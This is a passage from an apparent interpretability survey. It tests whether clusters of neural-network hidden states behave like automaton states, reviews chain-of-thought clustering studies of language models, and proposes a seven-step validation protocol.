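| The same, after replacement with a wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

For the easy and medium sources, knowing the previous region as well as the current one slightly improves prediction of the next region, so the four regions form a Markov chain only approximately. For the hard source, neither the current region nor the previous one helps predict the next.

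The swap results for the hard source are more ambiguous. Swaps between regions changed the output more than swaps within a region in all five seeds, even though the clusters had no recoverable transitions. Distance alone could explain this. The effect is small partly because the hard source's states predict similar symbols, so no swap could change the output much. The ratio of the between-region effect to the within-region effect partly corrects for this, and it falls from 27 to 11 to 3.

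For the replacement test, X overwrote the activation at position 12 with a cluster's centre and compared the model's next prediction with the true symbol probabilities of the corresponding state. With the easy and medium sources, only the correct centre brought the prediction closer to those probabilities. With the hard source, a wrong centre improved the prediction almost as much, so the improvement depended little on which state the centre represented.

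Even the correct centre left a divergence of 0.323 in the easy case, probably because the model can rarely be certain of the state. An ideal observer of the easy source names the current state correctly only 55.7% of the time, so a centre represents a typical belief about the state, while the target is calculated as if the state were known. The test also covers only the next symbol, so it would miss a difference between two states that appears only later, as happens with the boards in Vafa and colleagues' version of Connect-4.

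### What the controls change

The untrained transformer scored 0.120 on the easy source, compared with 0.114 after training. This difference is well within the variation between seeds. Recovering the easy source's transitions therefore isn't evidence that training created the structure. When each symbol nearly reveals the state, even random weights produce activations that k-means can sort by state.

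For the medium source, training improved the score in every seed, by an average of 0.049. This is the benchmark's best evidence of learned structure, and the swap and replacement results for the same models support it. For the hard source, the untrained network scored slightly better than the trained one.

The last row of the first table is a less useful control. Clusters of the last four symbols scored far worse than random labels because k-means grouped the four-symbol sequences badly. The sequences do contain the relevant information, since a linear map recovered the correct beliefs from them at least as accurately as from the trained activations. Beating this control therefore does not show that the transformer retains information from before the last four symbols. Training did not reliably improve the recovery of beliefs, so a belief probe also needs an untrained control.

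X repeated the experiment with a second transition matrix, under which the states tend to occur in a cycle. The scores were 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466, compared with 0.408 for random labels, so the hard source failed again. Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few active features, didn't help either.

The benchmark makes the task easier than it is in practice, because K-means received the true number of states and the matching used labels that nobody has for an ordinary network. The interventions tested one point in small models, and the replacements used a single position. X added the untrained transition control, the second matrix and the test of surprise after the main experiment. The results show how these tests behave when we know the answer, and X says that they support no claim about large language models.

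### Clusters of reasoning steps in language models

Since 2025, several research groups have applied similar descriptions to chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. They usually take one vector per sentence or reasoning step, cluster the vectors, and count the transitions between clusters.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, sorted the steps of three small language models into five clusters. They supported the clusters with two-dimensional plots, transition diagrams, hand-written descriptions, and each cluster's average position in the answer, none of which is one of the five tests.

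Their method also creates much of the order they find. It describes each step by the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that sums contributions from all steps so far. Each contribution has no negative eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of the sum never decrease from one step to the next. Clusters of them will therefore tend to appear in a fixed order whatever the text is about, and probably in an untrained network too. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses the same kind of clustering.

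*Topology of Reasoning* (2025) turns clusters of reasoning steps into a graph and measures properties such as its diameter and number of cycles. These measurements are only as meaningful as the nodes. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) objects that k-means centres have no intrinsic dynamical meaning, and that the graph changes with the layer, the division into steps, the clustering algorithm and the stage of training. It proposes grouping histories whose predicted futures agree to a fixed precision, which is a probabilistic form of Myhill–Nerode equivalence.

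Comparing clusters with independently assigned labels can also expose a problem. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorted sentence vectors into 12 clusters and compared them with descriptions of what each sentence did in the reasoning. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for identical ones. The clusters may reflect something the descriptions leave out, but we can't treat them as the reasoning functions the descriptions name.

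### Regimes with their own dynamics

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a model with four "regimes" to sentence vectors from eight language models and tested it on unseen sequences. Each regime has its own affine map for predicting the next vector, and a Markov chain governs the switches between regimes. The model explained about 68% of the variance in the next vector, compared with 51% for a single affine map. Sequences simulated from the model also resembled the real ones in step size, correlations over time and regime frequencies.

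These results support the model as a whole, not its four symbols alone. In a separate comparison, the full model explained 74% of the variance and a version without regimes explained 58%. Predictions that used the regime but ignored the vector's position within it explained only 35%. The position carries more information than the symbol, so a sequence of regimes would omit most of what makes the next vector predictable.

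Carson and Reisizadeh identified the regimes from the errors of the single affine map, and these errors depend on where the hidden state goes next. Two nearly identical hidden states can therefore belong to different regimes, so a regime is also not a region in the sense used for automata.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted similar regimes to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, before and after training for reasoning. To test the Markov property, they checked whether the matrix of two-step transition probabilities was the square of the one-step matrix, as it is in a Markov chain. The reasoning models' regimes satisfied this relation more closely than a shuffled baseline did, but the comparison is hard to interpret because a shuffled sequence also satisfies it, apart from sampling error. In most runs of the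 reasoning models, a first-order chain also scored best on the Bayesian information criterion. As the Oz example shows, this can happen even when earlier symbols matter.

Shuffling the sentences gave clearer evidence. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on school mathematics problems, the average stay in a regime fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0, and the regimes then predicted worse than a single affine map. So the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning, but not on reasoning training. In all six detailed comparisons between a reasoning model and its base model, adding regimes improved prediction more for the base model. The base model can't replace an untrained control, because it is also a trained network.

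Harrasse and colleagues' "state swap" exchanges the regime labels inside the fitted model but doesn't change the language model's activations. The fitting procedure assigns labels to make each regime's map suit its part of the sequence, so exchanging them should make predictions worse whether or not the language model uses the regimes. In another experiment, they nudged a base model's activations towards transitions typical of the reasoning model. The base model then did better on difficult problems that it had consistently failed. This is good evidence that the nudge helps, but it doesn't test whether hidden states in the same regime are interchangeable.

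### Compressing the history before clustering

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compressed the vectors before clustering them. They trained an encoder to turn a middle layer's vectors for the entire text so far into 128 numbers. A second network predicts the next 128 numbers from these. Because the encoder summarizes all the text so far, its output partly makes up for the transformer's lack of a recurrent state.

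For the model GPT-OSS-20B, the summaries were grouped into 64 clusters, which were then merged into 12 groups. On unseen mathematics solutions, the group label stayed the same through whole stretches of text, such as setting up a problem or checking an answer. Clustering the raw hidden vectors instead gave labels that switched at seemingly arbitrary words.

In every model and dataset tested, the 128 numbers predicted their own next values better than raw vectors and several other representations did. That is encouraging but not surprising, since the encoder had learned to make them predictable. The comparison also did not test the 12 symbols.

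They then used a gentler version of the replacement test, nudging the hidden state towards a cluster's centre. When they steered towards a cluster for resolving ambiguities, the expected behaviour appeared in 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 when they steered with features from a sparse autoencoder. Steering also made the model sum the numbers from 1 to 11 with a formula instead of adding them one by one. Steering towards one-by-one addition failed for the numbers from 1 to 61, where the model still used the formula. Steering towards a centre can therefore influence the model, but only among methods it might already have used.

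| Study | Unseen sequences | Region before last | Free-running comparison | Same-region swap | Replacement with a centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | skipped | skipped | skipped | skipped | skipped |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | passed with positions, poor with symbols alone | skipped | passed with positions | skipped | skipped |
| Harrasse and colleagues | partly: similar regimes across datasets | passed, weak test | skipped | skipped; exchanged labels only | skipped; nudged transitions |
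| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | passed for 128 numbers, not for symbols | skipped | skipped | skipped | partly passed, by nudging |

None of these four studies has shown that two hidden states with the same symbol are interchangeable, which is the most important requirement for an automaton state.

Some related work doesn't need that property. *ReGA* (2025) clusters safety-related representations and uses a Markov chain over them to score inputs as safe or harmful, so it should be judged on whether it detects harmful inputs. *PRISM* (2026) fits Markov chains to categories that another language model assigns to the text of each reasoning step. Such a chain is a useful baseline for hidden-state clusters because it shows how much structure is already visible in the text.

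### A protocol for a candidate clustering

Given a trained network and a clustering of its hidden states, we can test the clustering with the following checks, ordered from least to most computation.

1. Fix the layer, the time step, the number of clusters and the boundaries. Set aside new sequences, including some much longer than those used for fitting. If the clustering needs changes after a test, the next test needs fresh sequences.

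2. Apply the same procedure to an untrained copy of the network and to labels based on the last few input symbols. If either predicts transitions as well as the trained network does, the transitions are not evidence of learning. The clustering may still be accurate.

3. For each region and input letter, record the next region on the new sequences. Two successors that behave differently refute the region as an automaton state, however rare one of them is. We can then split the region, as Ginn and colleagues do when one symbol leads to different outputs or destinations, and start again. If the claim is only that the regions form a Markov chain, several successors are allowed.

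4. Check whether the current region improves prediction, and then whether the region before it improves prediction further, with the input letter known in both cases. No gain from the current region means that the itinerary tells us nothing beyond the input. A clear further gain refutes the claim that the regions are Markov states.

5. Swap hidden states within regions and compare the outputs over many later steps. In a recurrent network without noise, one changed answer refutes the automaton. In a transformer, the clustering fails if swaps within a region change the output as much as equally large swaps between regions.

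6. Replace hidden states with their regions' centres, first once and then at every step. If the outputs change but the swaps in step 5 did not change them, the centre is probably a bad representative. If both change them, the position within the region matters and the symbol is not enough.

7. Let the fitted machine run for much longer than the fitting sequences and compare its statistics with the network's. A mismatch that grows with length suggests drift or missing memory.

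We should also repeat the clustering with other settings. *Detecting recurrence domains of dynamical systems by symbolic dynamics* (beim Graben and Hutt, 2012) describes an alternative to k-means that makes this easy. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around every recorded state and merges the balls that overlap. For the Lorenz system, the symbols stayed much the same over a range of radii, but at the radius beim Graben and Hutt selected, a gap in the data split one of the system's two lobes into two regions. If the boundaries move a lot between reasonable settings, we need to test each partition separately.

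The steeper parity network shows how the tests work together. The table compares the correct cut at 0 with the bad cut at 0.95, which creates the regions *low* and *high*.

| Test | Cut at 0 | Cut at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions on strings of 100 letters | 100% correct | 99% correct |
| Region before last, when the network reads a 1 in *low* | (adds nothing) | *high* always follows if the previous region was *high*, but only 85% of the time if it was *low* |
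| Swap within a region | never changes an answer | the strings 0 and 1 both lead to *low*, but the network accepts only 0 |
| Replacement with the centre | never changes an answer | the centre of *low* is about −0.81, so replacing the state after the string 0 reverses the answer |
| Long-run frequencies on random input | match | match |

The 85% comes from all strings of ten letters. The bad cut looks almost perfect on transitions and passes the long-run comparison, but a single swap between two one-letter strings refutes it.
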